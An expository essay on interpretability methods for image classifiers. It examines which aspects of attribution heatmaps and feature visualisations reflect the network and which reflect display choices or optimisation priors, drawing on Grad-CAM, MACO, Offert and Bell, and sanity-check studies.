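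A colour photograph has three attributions per pixel, and the display usually merges them into one. Suppose the attributions for red, green and blue are 0.5, −0.4 and −0.1. Simonyan and colleagues take the largest absolute value, which is 0.5. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) adds up the absolute values, which gives 1. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* adds up the attributions first and then takes the absolute value, which gives 0. The same pixel can therefore be bright in one heatmap and blank in another, even if the network and attribution method are the same.

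A few pixels often have far larger attributions than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues write that without a cap, this may make a heatmap almost entirely black, so they cap the values at the 99th percentile. This makes the rest of the heatmap visible, but all the pixels in the top 1% now share a colour, so a reader can't tell whether one pixel's attribution is twice or a hundred times another's.

The display then rescales the values to fit the colour scale. Researchers often rescale each image separately, dividing by that image's own maximum. The hottest pixel of every heatmap then gets the same shade, so a grain with very weak attributions looks just like a grain with strong ones. Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem with networks that detect damage in barley grains, as they describe in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*.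 They recommend using one normalising value for a whole set of heatmaps, preferably the 99th percentile over the set. Readers can then compare grains, although some heatmaps will be very pale.

Such choices can also change the results of a study. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) uses attributions from four models to predict which objects people look at as they listen to a sentence. The researchers found an effect before the sentence reached its object for all four models when they set negative attributions to zero, but for none when they left the attributions unchanged. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* (2026) measures how well explanations based on two representations of the same heart recordings agree. Using absolute values, the researchers found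 practically no agreement (a rank correlation of −0.07) when they mapped explanations from one representation onto the other.

### How 49 numbers become a smooth blob

Grad-CAM produces a coarse grid, which the display has to enlarge to fit the image. *Winsor-CAM* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case in which a grid of 7 by 7 numbers covers a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so each number covers a square of 32 by 32 pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement fills the whole square with one colour. Bilinear enlargement, the default in most Grad-CAM software, blends the colours of neighbouring cells.

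Suppose that one cell has an attribution of 1 and all the others have 0. Bilinear enlargement gives a pixel that lies $p$ pixels to the side of the cell's centre and $q$ pixels above or below it, each at most 32, the value

$$A(p, q) = \left(1 - \frac{p}{32}\right)\left(1 - \frac{q}{32}\right).$$

The value falls to a half at 16 pixels directly to the side, and at about 13 pixels along the diagonal. A viewer therefore sees a soft, nearly round patch 64 pixels wide, more than a quarter of the photograph's width. The patch's shape comes entirely from the formula, so an elephant's eye, a road sign and the corner of a window would all produce the same patch if they activated the same cell.

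*F-CAM* (2021) points out that interpolation of this kind ignores the colour and texture of objects, so the edges of the patches don't match the edges of anything in the photograph. Wall and colleagues think that the blocky version is arguably more faithful to the network and the smooth version easier to read. They also warn that the choice can bias viewers' impressions of a heatmap's precision. The blocky version seems preferable when precision matters, because a grid of squares is hard to mistake for the outline of a tumour. But the edges of the squares don't mark real boundaries either, because the activation in a cell usually depends on a much larger area of the photograph than its square in the display.

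Some researchers deliberately add further smoothing. *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses heatmaps to mark the part of an object that someone would use for a given action. The raw values were too concentrated, so the researchers raised them to the power of 0.75, which turns 0.25 into about 0.35, and then blurred them so that the highlighted area would cover the whole part. This makes sense for marking a handle, but the width of the highlighted area then reflects the researchers' choice.

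### Colour scales and the photograph underneath

A good colour scale makes equal differences in attribution look equally large, but many scales don't. Some have flat spots, where the colour barely seems to change. Kovesi's *How to Design Good Colour Maps* reports that these can hide a feature as large as a tenth of the data's range, so on a heatmap that runs from 0 to 1, pixels with values of 0.6 and 0.7 might look the same. Other scales have sudden jumps, which make a boundary appear where the numbers change gradually. *The misuse of colour in science communication* (Crameri, Shephard and Heron, 2020) objects to rainbow scales because they distort data in this way, and to red–green scales because some colour-blind readers can't use them, but both remain common in science.

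The colour scale also has to suit the type of attribution. A sequential scale runs steadily from low to high, which suits absolute values. A diverging scale has a neutral colour in the middle, which suits signed attributions if that colour stands for zero. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* shows the same signal in three colour scales. The rainbow and diverging scales hide fine details that the sequential one shows.

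There is less research on colour scales for neural network heatmaps in particular. In *See What I Mean?* (Labarta, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), 455 people viewed 16 photographs with heatmaps and judged whether each photograph had been classified correctly. The heatmaps used three scales: blue-white-red, a similar scale called Coolwarm, and Cividis, which is optimised for colour-blind readers. Participants were right 51.4% of the time, about as often as by guessing, and the paper reports no significant differences between the scales. Participants with visual impairments felt less confident and put in more effort than the others. Contrary to expectation, the gap was wider with Cividis than with blue-white-red.

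Colour scales may still affect how well people read heatmaps. The participants could hardly do the task with any of the scales, so a bad scale could not have lowered their accuracy much. The tabulated significance tests compare people with and without impairments, not one scale with another. The scales also differ in more than legibility. White makes the middle value easy to find in the blue-white-red scale, while the middle of Cividis is a grey that doesn't stand out.

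Colour scales may affect AI models too. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) reports that recolouring biomedical images changes vision-language models' answers about them. The researchers used one grey and five coloured scales, all of which get lighter as the values rise, so the six versions of an image contain almost exactly the same information. They did not test heatmaps, but a model that reads heatmaps may well have the same weakness.

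Finally, the display often lays the heatmap over the photograph. If the heatmap has opacity $t$, the colour on the screen is

$$D = (1 - t)\,P + t\,C,$$

where $P$ is the photograph's colour and $C$ the colour for the attribution. Take two pixels with the same attribution, for which the scale prescribes a brightness of 0.6, and an opacity of 0.5. If one pixel lies on a dark trunk with a brightness of 0.2 and the other on pale sky with 0.9, they appear on the screen with brightnesses of 0.4 and 0.75. To recover the attributions, a reader would have to subtract the photograph, which nobody can do accurately by eye.

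### Six aspects and what determines them

**Position** depends mainly on the network and is the aspect readers can trust most, but its precision depends on the method. A gradient heatmap assigns a value to each pixel. A Grad-CAM heatmap enlarged by bilinear interpolation reaches its highest value at the centre of a grid cell, so a 7 by 7 grid allows only 49 positions for the peak. If the peak of such a heatmap is a few pixels to the left of a nodule, that offset is not meaningful.

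The colour scale determines which **hue** stands for which attribution, and scales vary even within single papers. Sundararajan and colleagues use red for negative attributions on a photograph of a retina, but for positive ones in a set of questions. In a figure by Selvaraju and colleagues, red marks the evidence for a class in the Grad-CAM panels, while blue marks it in panels made by covering parts of the photograph. Once the scale is fixed, the hue at a given point depends on the network.

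**Brightness** within a single heatmap usually shows which attributions are larger, as long as the scale gets steadily lighter or darker and no photograph shows through. Brightness is comparable between heatmaps only if they use the same normalising value.

The **sharpness of an edge** can come from the network, the enlargement or the photograph. In Grad-CAM heatmaps, it mostly comes from the enlargement. Smilkov and colleagues warn that when a heatmap multiplies the gradient by the input, a border between black and white in the photograph can produce an edge that isn't in the gradient. If the gradient is 0.02 on both sides of the border and the pixel values are 0 and 1, the attributions are 0 and 0.02. The heatmap then shows a crisp outline even though the network is equally sensitive on both sides. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*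 argues against this multiplication for images because it artificially enhances the picture. That seems too strict for readers who want to know what each pixel adds to the score, but the crisp outline isn't evidence that the network has recognised a shape.

The **size of a blob** partly reflects how many neighbouring cells have high attributions, which depends on the network. But even a single cell produces a blob, and its apparent size depends on the threshold that the display or the viewer uses. Selvaraju and colleagues draw boxes around regions that exceed 15% of the maximum. For the single hot cell described above, this box would be about 54 pixels wide, while a 50% threshold would make it 32 pixels wide. Wall and colleagues combine heatmaps from all of a network's convolutional layers and let the user adjust how much the strongest layers dominate. When they increased this setting for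 a photograph of a goldfish, the highlighted area changed from fine details to broad regions, although the network and the photograph stayed the same.

**Blank areas** are the hardest aspect to interpret because they have many possible causes. The network may be insensitive to that part of the photograph. But the area's effect may also have levelled off, its colour may match the baseline, the attributions for its three colour channels may cancel out, or it may count against the class when the method removes negative values. The display can also create blank areas. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) sets every value below the 80th percentile to the bottom of the scale, so about four fifths of each heatmap will be blank whatever the network computes. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) uses a threshold at the 99th percentile for brain scans, partly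 because this gave the best scores for locating the relevant tissue. A neurologist who sees one small coloured spot could easily assume that the network ignored the rest of the brain.

### What a caption has to state

A colour bar labelled "low" to "high" leaves nearly all of this open. For a heatmap to have a determinate key, its caption must specify:

- the network, the class, and whether the attributions explain the logit or the probability
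- the attribution method, including its baseline, its layer or the amount of added noise, where these apply
- what happened to negative values, and how the display merged the colour channels
- any clipping, threshold or change of scale, and the numbers at both ends of the colour bar
- whether other heatmaps in the figure share the same range
- the size of the original grid, how the display enlarged it, and any additional blurring
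- the opacity of the overlay, preferably with the bare photograph beside it.

*LibraGrad* (2024) describes its display steps almost completely. The researchers removed negative values, divided by the 99th percentile, enlarged the grid by bicubic interpolation and limited the result to the range from 0 to 1. Readers can therefore tell that a blank area may contain negative evidence and that the smooth edges come from the enlargement. Reporting the value of the 99th percentile for each heatmap would also show them how strong the attributions were.

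For a Grad-CAM heatmap of an elephant, a sufficient caption might be: "Grad-CAM for the 'elephant' logit of ResNet-50, last convolutional layer, 7 by 7 cells without interpolation. Negative values set to zero. All six panels share a linear scale from 0 to 5.2, without clipping. Opacity 40%; original photographs on the left." These four short sentences take up little space, so lack of space is not a good reason to omit them. A journal could move some details to the methods section, but the class, the method and the range need to stay beside the image because people copy figures into slides without the text.

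*Self-Supervised Continuous Colormap Recovery from a 2D Scalar Field Visualization* (2025) presents a method for reconstructing the colour scale of a plot that has no legend. For a heatmap, even a perfect reconstruction would give only the order of the colours. The four-input classifier and its ten-times-weaker copy would still have identical heatmaps, and a reader couldn't tell from the colours alone whether a blank patch had an attribution of zero or merely matched a black baseline.

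## Which aspects of a feature visualisation carry meaning?

The colours and shapes in a feature visualisation result from a search that depends only partly on the unit, so readers have to work out which aspects are due to the unit and which to how researchers ran the search. A good caption can give a complete key to a heatmap because researchers choose what each colour stands for, but they don't choose what yellow or a curved edge stands for in a feature visualisation.

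### Why the simplest search ends in noise

Researchers usually call the procedure that Erhan and colleagues introduced activation maximisation. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, write one step of it as

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t},$$

where $x_t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $a$ is the unit's activation, and $R$ is a penalty that is high for images the researchers want to avoid. The first two terms describe the original search from random noise, and the last one corrects for the penalty. Researchers still use and extend the method: Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, apply it to the intermediate layers of both older convolutional networks and newer vision transformers.

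Without a penalty, the search usually produces an image that nobody can interpret. Nguyen et al. show one for the "bell pepper" unit of the classifier CaffeNet. CaffeNet labels the image a bell pepper, but people see only fine-grained noise.

Tiny changes to an image can add up because it contains so many numbers. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose the entries of the gradient have an average size of 0.001, and the search changes each colour value by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction raises the activation. The activation rises by about 150,528 × 0.001 × 0.01, or 1.5, although a viewer would hardly notice the change. Drawing a pepper would take coordinated changes to thousands of pixels, and nothing in the gradient requires that coordination.

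The network's architecture also contributes to the noise. Some layers skip positions or keep only the largest of several neighbouring activations, so the gradient is stronger at some pixels than at those beside them. *Feature Visualization* identifies the resulting chequerboard patterns as an important source of the noise, though Olah and his co-authors say they don't fully understand it.

### What each remedy adds to the image

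Any image can be broken down into waves of light and dark. Broad shapes consist mostly of low-frequency waves, and fine detail of high-frequency ones. A common way to reduce noise is to penalise high frequencies, for example with a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 gets a penalty of 3, while 0, 0, 1, 1 gets a penalty of 1. Blurring the image at every step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, because an edge is also a sharp difference between neighbouring pixels. A soft outline may therefore result from the penalty or the blurring rather than from what the unit responds to.

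Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before each step, so that the search raises the average activation over many slightly different versions. A pattern of alternating light and dark pixels might raise the activation in one position and lower it equally when shifted by one pixel, so its average effect is zero. A band 40 pixels wide hardly changes when shifted by one pixel, so it stays in the image. Olah and colleagues shifted their images by up to 16 pixels and rotated them by up to five degrees. The method favours patterns that tolerate small movements, even if the unit itself is sensitive to exact placement.

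They also changed the quantities that the search adjusts. In photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, and so do the three colour channels. The search therefore adjusts a list of numbers $z$ that describes waves and decorrelated colours, and software converts it into pixels with $x = Mz$. A step of size $\epsilon$ in $z$ changes the pixels by

$$\Delta x = \epsilon\, M M^{T} \frac{\partial a}{\partial x}.$$

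If $M$ multiplies a coarse wave by 10 and a fine one by 1, the coarse wave grows 100 times as fast for the same gradient. The colour correlations come from measurements of the training photographs, so the image's colours partly reflect those photographs.

Image generators add much more. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a second network $G$ that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The search adjusts the code instead of the pixels:

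$$h^* = \arg\max_h \big(a(G(h)) - \lambda \lVert h \rVert\big).$$

The search can find only images that the generator $G$ can produce, so many results look almost like photographs. The generator's weaknesses also affect the images. $G$ produced poor faces, so a unit may respond to faces even if its image shows no clear face. The images also got worse the more the network under study differed from CaffeNet, which the generator was based on.

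Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, wanted legible images of large modern networks without a generator. They found that visualisations of a vision transformer made by Olah's method contained far more high-frequency detail than photographs do. Their method, MACO, uses the fact that each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. MACO fixes the magnitudes $r$ at their average over a large set of photographs and optimises only the phases $\varphi$:

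$$\varphi^* = \arg\max_\varphi\; \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[a\big(\tau(\mathcal{F}^{-1}(r e^{i\varphi}))\big)\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ turns the waves back into an image, and $\tau$ is a random crop with some added noise. Fel and colleagues cite psychological experiments showing that people recognise objects mainly by phase. But every MACO image has the same overall mixture of coarse and fine detail, whatever the unit responds to. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative visualisation may have to depart from the frequencies of natural images.

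According to *Don't trust your eyes*, successive priors made feature visualisations more intuitively appealing, while good tests of their reliability were still lacking.

### Offert and Bell's argument

In *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, the media scholar Fabian Offert (2017) calls priors a form of "pre-interpretation". He doubts that they merely clean up the image, because they express the network's internal states in terms of natural images before any viewer interprets them. Those states may not correspond to any human concept.

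Offert later developed this argument with the art historian Peter Bell. They start from the unconstrained image, which may well be the closest visualisation of what the unit has learned but means nothing to a human observer. They attribute this to a mismatch between how people expect a vision network to represent the world and how it does. One part of the mismatch is that networks rely heavily on texture, including fine patterns that people find meaningless. The other is that networks spread each concept over many units and reuse those units for other concepts, so a visualisation of one unit may mix several kinds of object.

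Researchers add constraints to make a feature visualisation legible. Frequency penalties and random shifts give it visible structure, and a generator gives it separate, recognisable objects. In Offert and Bell's view, each constraint removes some of what is peculiar to the network and replaces it with a human way of seeing that the network doesn't have. They conclude that a feature visualisation's legibility is inversely proportional to how much it represents the network.

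They therefore call feature visualisations illustrations rather than traces such as photographs. They also call them "technical metapictures", adapting the art theorist W. J. T. Mitchell's term for pictures about pictures. On this account, a feature visualisation offers a theory of how a machine sees, and it needs interpretation twice, from researchers when they add the constraints and from viewers when they look at the result.

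Offert and Bell still think the images are useful for finding biases in training data. They visualised the output units of InceptionV3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, and selected some surprising results by hand. The image for "fence" seemed to contain people confined behind fences. They checked the roughly 1,300 training photographs for that class and found a few such scenes. They also ran a Google image search on one of these photographs, in which the person was more prominent than the fence, and it returned the Wikipedia article on chain-link fencing. They admit they can't verify a connection between Google's algorithm and ImageNet.

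Offert and Bell's image for "sunglasses" contained parts of faces and what looked like landscapes reflected in the lenses. Many training photographs were close-ups in which the glasses reflected the surroundings or the photographer. Offert and Bell first took the landscapes for deserts, but later decided the desert was an illusion. They use the mistake to show how much context viewers bring to these images.

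These examples are hard to reconcile with the claim that the images aren't traces. If the people behind the fence had come entirely from the constraints or from the viewers' imagination, the image couldn't have led anyone to a bias in the training data. A photograph taken through a yellow filter is still a trace of the scene, even though the filter affects every colour in it. Offert and Bell show that feature visualisations depend on more than the network, but it doesn't follow that no aspect of them depends on the network.

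### Replies from researchers who make the images

*Feature Visualization* argues that decorrelating the search changes its path but not which images are optima. As long as $M$ is invertible, every image corresponds to exactly one $z$, so the image with the highest activation stays the same. If this is right, decorrelation can make an image more legible without adding a preference for legible images.

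This reply is good but covers only one of the five remedies. Penalties and random shifts change the quantity that the search maximises, while generators and MACO restrict the images it can reach. Olah and colleagues are cautious even about the decorrelated search, because there may be many local peaks and the coordinates affect which one the search climbs. They stopped after 2,560 steps, and further steps would have kept changing the image. With the other remedies switched off, the new coordinates alone seemed to reduce the noise. A published image shows where the search stopped, so it depends on the path the search took.

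Olah and colleagues can also reply that they don't rely on a single image. Their diverse optimisation, which produced fur instead of eyes for unit 143, generates a set of images and rewards them for differing. The software records which channels tend to be active together in each image, and lowers the set's score if these records are too similar. One unit yielded several kinds of ball, while another yielded cats, foxes and cars. Such a set shows which aspects a unit doesn't need, but the pressure to differ can also introduce unrelated details, including eyes. Offert, too, had recommended using many images instead of one.

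A third reply is that the unconstrained image may not deserve its privileged status. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that the image with the highest score may be very unlike the images the unit normally receives. Similarly, if a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads.

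The same paper partly supports Offert and Bell too. Maximising $a(x) - \lambda R(x)$ is equivalent to finding the peak of

$$\pi(x) \propto e^{a(x)} \times e^{-\lambda R(x)}.$$

The first factor depends on the unit, and the second on what the researchers consider a reasonable image. The visualisation mixes the two, and a viewer can't separate them by looking.

### Is the inverse relation proved?

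Offert and Bell argue that the more legible an image is, the less well it represents the network. They support this with an account of how the methods developed and with selected images, but they don't measure either quality. They also assume that a unit's highest possible activation is the best guide to what it has learned.

A made-up unit shows why that assumption matters. Its activation is $a = u + 5v$, where $u$ is the strength of broad stripes and $v$ is the strength of a fine pattern that people can't see. Both can range from 0 to 1, but in photographs $v$ never exceeds 0.1. At the unconstrained optimum, $u = v = 1$ and the activation is 6, with the invisible pattern contributing 5. In photographs, the fine pattern contributes at most 0.5, while the stripes can contribute up to 1.

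A prior that limits $v$ to 0.1 makes the stripes easier to see and shows more accurately what activates the unit in photographs. A stronger prior that removes the fine pattern makes the image a little clearer but hides the pattern's effect on the unit. So legibility and accuracy can rise together up to a point and then conflict. The unconstrained image is still better for finding out how an attacker could fool the network.

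Published measurements also don't show a simple inverse relation. Fel and colleagues removed parts of MACO one after another and compared the results with Olah's earlier method, using the vision transformer FlexiViT. They measured how far each image was from real photographs of the same class and how strongly it activated that class's logit.

| Method | Distance from real photographs | Logit |
|---|---|---|
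| MACO | 571.7 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency mask | 617.9 | 5.05 |
| Also without random crops | 680.1 | 8.18 |
| Also without added noise | 707.3 | 11.7 |
| Olah's method | 673.3 | 3.22 |
| Olah's method without random transformations | 735.9 | 12.4 |

Within each method, dropping the random transformations raises the logit and makes the images less like photographs, which is the trade-off Offert and Bell would expect. But complete MACO does better than Olah's complete method on both measures, so an image can become more natural without losing activation. Nguyen and colleagues likewise report, in their work on generators, no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its visualisation is.

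Zhou and colleagues compared visualisation methods at roughly equal activation, using 100 units extracted from DINOv3, a recent vision model. Four people rated how clearly each set of images conveyed a shared meaning, on a scale from 1 to 4. MACO averaged 1.92, and a method that uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, averaged 2.92. Offert and Bell could fairly reply that the diffusion model supplied the extra clarity. Images that activate a unit equally may still differ in how much they reveal about it, and Zhou and colleagues warn that a prior based on natural images may miss unnatural evidence that the model relies on.

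Legibility can also come from the network itself, not only from constraints that researchers add. Fel and colleagues note that the high-frequency patterns appear less often in networks trained to resist adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them, so some networks should produce more legible images than others under the same constraints. Legibility also varies between units. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), participants found some visualisations intuitive but could not match others to any concept.

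Offert and Bell have therefore illustrated the inverse relation but not proved it, and as a general law it is probably false. But strong priors can add convincing detail, and a viewer can't tell from the image alone where the detail came from. This weaker claim is common among researchers who make feature visualisations. Fel and colleagues avoid generators for this reason, and Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) avoided them in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* so that the images' content would be causally linked to the unit's activation.

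### A test for individual aspects

Researchers can apply the test for a trace to one aspect at a time, and vary the priors as well as the random seed. An aspect then carries meaning about a unit if it persists across seeds and priors but changes with the unit. For a measurable aspect, such as the proportion of yellow pixels, let $v$ be its value in an image made for unit $u$ with prior $p$ and seed $s$. Researchers could then calculate

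$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}_u\big(\mathbb{E}_{p,s}[v]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(v)}.$$

The numerator is the variance of the units' averages, and the denominator is the variance over all images. A value near 1 means the aspect depends mostly on the unit, and a value near 0 means it depends mostly on the procedure.

This test might well have given the wrong result for unit 143. Searches from different seeds often end in similar images, so the eyes could have reappeared in every repetition and passed the test, although the unit doesn't need them. Researchers should therefore include images from diverse optimisation, which makes the images differ from one another. If a unit responds to cats, foxes and cars, hardly any shape will persist across such a set. Researchers then have to test whether cats, foxes and cars keep appearing for this unit and not for others.

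An aspect that fails the test can still be informative. Fine-grained noise disappears under most priors because researchers designed them to remove it, but the noise shows that the network responds to patterns people can't interpret. Passing the test is good evidence that an aspect carries meaning, but it doesn't establish that the aspect matters in ordinary use, since *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that an adversary can manipulate feature visualisations while preserving a model's predictive performance.

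Nguyen and colleagues ran the best existing test of the second condition, an experiment to find out whether their images reflected the units or the generator. They trained three networks, each on 1,000 classes of normal photographs and 1,000 classes of altered ones. They altered the photographs by cutting them into quarters and rearranging the pieces for the first network, reordering the colour channels for the second, and blurring the images for the third. They then visualised all the classes with the same generator, without retraining it. Units for the altered classes produced cut-up objects, unnatural colours and washed-out detail, while units for the normal classes often produced coherent, sharp and realistic images.

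### Hue, texture, repetition, position and shape

The colour experiment shows that **hue** can depend on the unit even when a strong prior favours natural colours, but a particular hue may still be accidental. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) grouped training photographs of each class by similarity and started a separate search from the average of 15 photographs in each group. For the "bell pepper" unit, the searches produced red, yellow and green peppers. The hue of any one pepper depends on the starting image, so it fails the test, but the set correctly suggests that the unit responds to peppers of several colours.

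*Peering Inside the Black Box* (Tasoff, 2020) describes two of Offert's images whose colours need to be checked against images of other units. A unit for bees seemed to respond to alternating yellow and dark stripes, and one for umbrellas to drooping shapes, human figures and cool colours. The yellow is probably meaningful if units for other insects produce different colours under the same settings. The cool colours around the umbrella could reflect photographs of rainy days, but if dozens of unrelated units also produce blue images, the settings are the more likely cause.

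Whether **texture** carries meaning depends on the scale. The fur of unit 143 does, because it persisted through diverse optimisation and other units in the same network produce quite different patterns. The overall amount of fine detail mostly doesn't, because frequency penalties reduce it and MACO gives every image the same amount. The blurring experiment shows that sharpness can carry meaning when the prior leaves it free to vary, but readers can compare the sharpness of two visualisations only if both use the same prior.

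Many feature visualisations show the same fragment over and over, such as several ostrich heads without bodies. This **repetition** usually carries little meaning, so an image full of ostrich heads is poor evidence that the unit responds to flocks. Each step of the search both strengthens the heads already present and starts new ones, because either change raises the activation. Optimising a whole channel, as Olah and colleagues mostly did, also encourages repetition, because a pattern that works in one place will raise the channel's total activation in other places too. In the generator study, codes based on convolutional layers gave highly repetitive images, while codes based on a later layer gave more coherent objects.

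**Position** is even less reliable for a channel, because a channel responds to a pattern the same way wherever it appears, except near the borders. The visualisation method can also determine where objects appear. To reduce repetition, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune updated the middle of the image more than the edges, which tends to put a single object in the centre.

The framing of an object can be more informative for an output unit. The generator often produced oddly framed school buses, and only 2% of the training photographs for that class showed the bus in a standard view. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues moved the standard-view photographs of buses and four other classes into new classes and retrained the network. The visualisations for the new classes showed entire buses with wheels and windows, and standing terriers. The generator was the same, so the framing had changed with the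 unit.

The **shape of whole objects** is the hardest case because the two halves of the test give opposite results. When the search adjusts pixels directly, the "bell pepper" unit often produces scattered pieces of pepper, and Nguyen and colleagues ask in their survey whether the network ever learned the whole vegetable. With a generator, whole objects appear, so shape doesn't persist across priors. But when the generator was held fixed, units trained on images with rearranged quarters produced rearranged objects. This second result seems to be the stronger evidence, because a search that adjusts pixels separately may be unable to assemble a whole pepper even if the network responds best to one. Persistence should therefore count only across priors that can produce the aspect being tested.

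The setting around an object can also carry meaning. When Nguyen and colleagues visualised a network at successive stages of training, the images for the swimming trunks unit at first showed people against a blue ocean, and only later showed the trunks. The generator stayed the same, so the ocean probably came from what the unit had learned by then. This makes Offert and Bell's reading of the fence more plausible, although finding people in the training photographs doesn't prove that the unit responds to them.

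Viewers can't use the test to decide what to call a shape. It could show that a horizon or a sandy hue recurs in images for "sunglasses", but not that the scene is a desert. The programmer Gabriel Goh used the same generator method to produce images that a pornography classifier rated least pornographic. Offert quotes Goh describing hills, streams and pleasant scenery, while Tasoff reports that most of the images look like cliffs or dams. Goh suspected that the developers had used landscapes as negative examples in training. Outsiders can't check this because the training photographs aren't public, but they could check whether the generator also produces landscapes when it minimises unrelated units.

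## Does a heatmap track the network it is said to show?

A heatmap tracks a network only if it changes when the network changes. Nobody can check this from a single heatmap. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, will outline a bird without using a network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that the edge detector's output looked strikingly similar to some common heatmaps, so they deliberately damaged the network and checked whether the heatmap changed.

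### Scrambling the weights

In their first test, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and recomputed the heatmap for the same photograph. They worked down from the output layer to the input, in 17 steps for the ImageNet classifier Inception v3. They also randomised single layers and left the others as trained, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing. A network with random weights can't recognise anything, so a heatmap that stays the same afterwards can't show what the network had learned.

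Gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, but guided backpropagation heatmaps didn't. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back to the pixels, which gives much cleaner images. Heatmaps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's attributions by Grad-CAM's, didn't change either.

The result for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on the measure of similarity. The shape of the bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation, and the absolute values of the attributions still correlated with the original ones. But when the researchers kept the plus and minus signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

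A made-up example with four pixels from a handwritten digit shows how this can happen. The pixel values are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and the trained network's gradient is 0.3, −0.2, 0.5 and −0.4, so gradient times input gives 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.4. If a randomised network has the gradient −0.6, 0.1, −0.3 and 0.7, the attributions become 0, 0, −0.3 and 0.7. Both signs have flipped, but a display of absolute values still colours the same two pixels, because the outline of the digit comes from the input, which is the same for both networks.

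In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on them. The network reached over 95% accuracy on those images by memorising them, but did no better than chance on new ones. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM heatmaps again changed. The guided backpropagation heatmaps changed somewhat, but they still highlighted parts of the digits that a viewer would find plausible.

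Scrambling the weights tests whether a heatmap reflects the network, whatever the network computes, while shuffling the labels tests whether it reflects the relation the network has learned between inputs and correct labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of randomly reassigning the diagnoses of CT scans. If the heatmaps stay the same, they can't have explained how the scans relate to the diagnoses.

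Passing either test shows only that a heatmap depends on the network. If a program coloured the pixels of each photograph according to the sum of the network's weights, its heatmaps would change with every randomisation but explain nothing.

### Why some heatmaps ignore the class

Guided backpropagation produces a clean image of the cat in a photograph even when researchers use it to explain the logit for an unrelated class. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why, starting with a network that has a single layer of random filters. The network takes the dot product of each filter $w$, a small pattern of weights, with a patch $y$ of the photograph, and the filter is active if $w \cdot y > 0$.

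The active filters all resemble the patch slightly, and differ from it in random ways. The plain gradient adds them up with positive and negative weights, so the resemblances cancel out and only noise remains. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the resemblances accumulate and the random differences cancel out. If the filters' weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $c$, the average contribution of a filter is

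$$\mathbb{E}\big[w \cdot \mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}.$$

This is a scaled copy of the patch. Together, the patches roughly reproduce the photograph, whichever class is chosen. For filters of 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

The argument for trained networks is less rigorous. Nie and colleagues observe that two neurons in VGG-16, an image classifier, have similar histograms of incoming weights, and infer that the modified gradients of any two such neurons are almost the same. But two histograms can match even if the large weights are in different places. The experiments are more convincing. Across 10,000 ImageNet photographs, switching to a different class changed the gradient heatmaps far more than the guided ones. When a tiny alteration to an image of a panda made VGG-16 misclassify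 it as a busby, a tall fur hat, the gradient heatmap changed a lot and the guided one hardly changed.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found a related problem in a larger family of methods. These methods start with a score at the output and distribute it backwards, layer by layer, according to their own rules instead of the gradient. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. Some common variants pass back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying by one matrix without negative entries after another. A two-by-two example shows the effect:

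$$M = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose an explanation of "cat" starts as (1, 0) and an explanation of "dog" as (0, 1), and each layer multiplies them by a matrix. After one layer they are (0.67, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.67). After three they are (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and after more layers a reader couldn't tell them apart. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices sends every starting vector in the same direction. Since the display rescales the heatmap, the final layers, which make the decision, have almost no influence on it.

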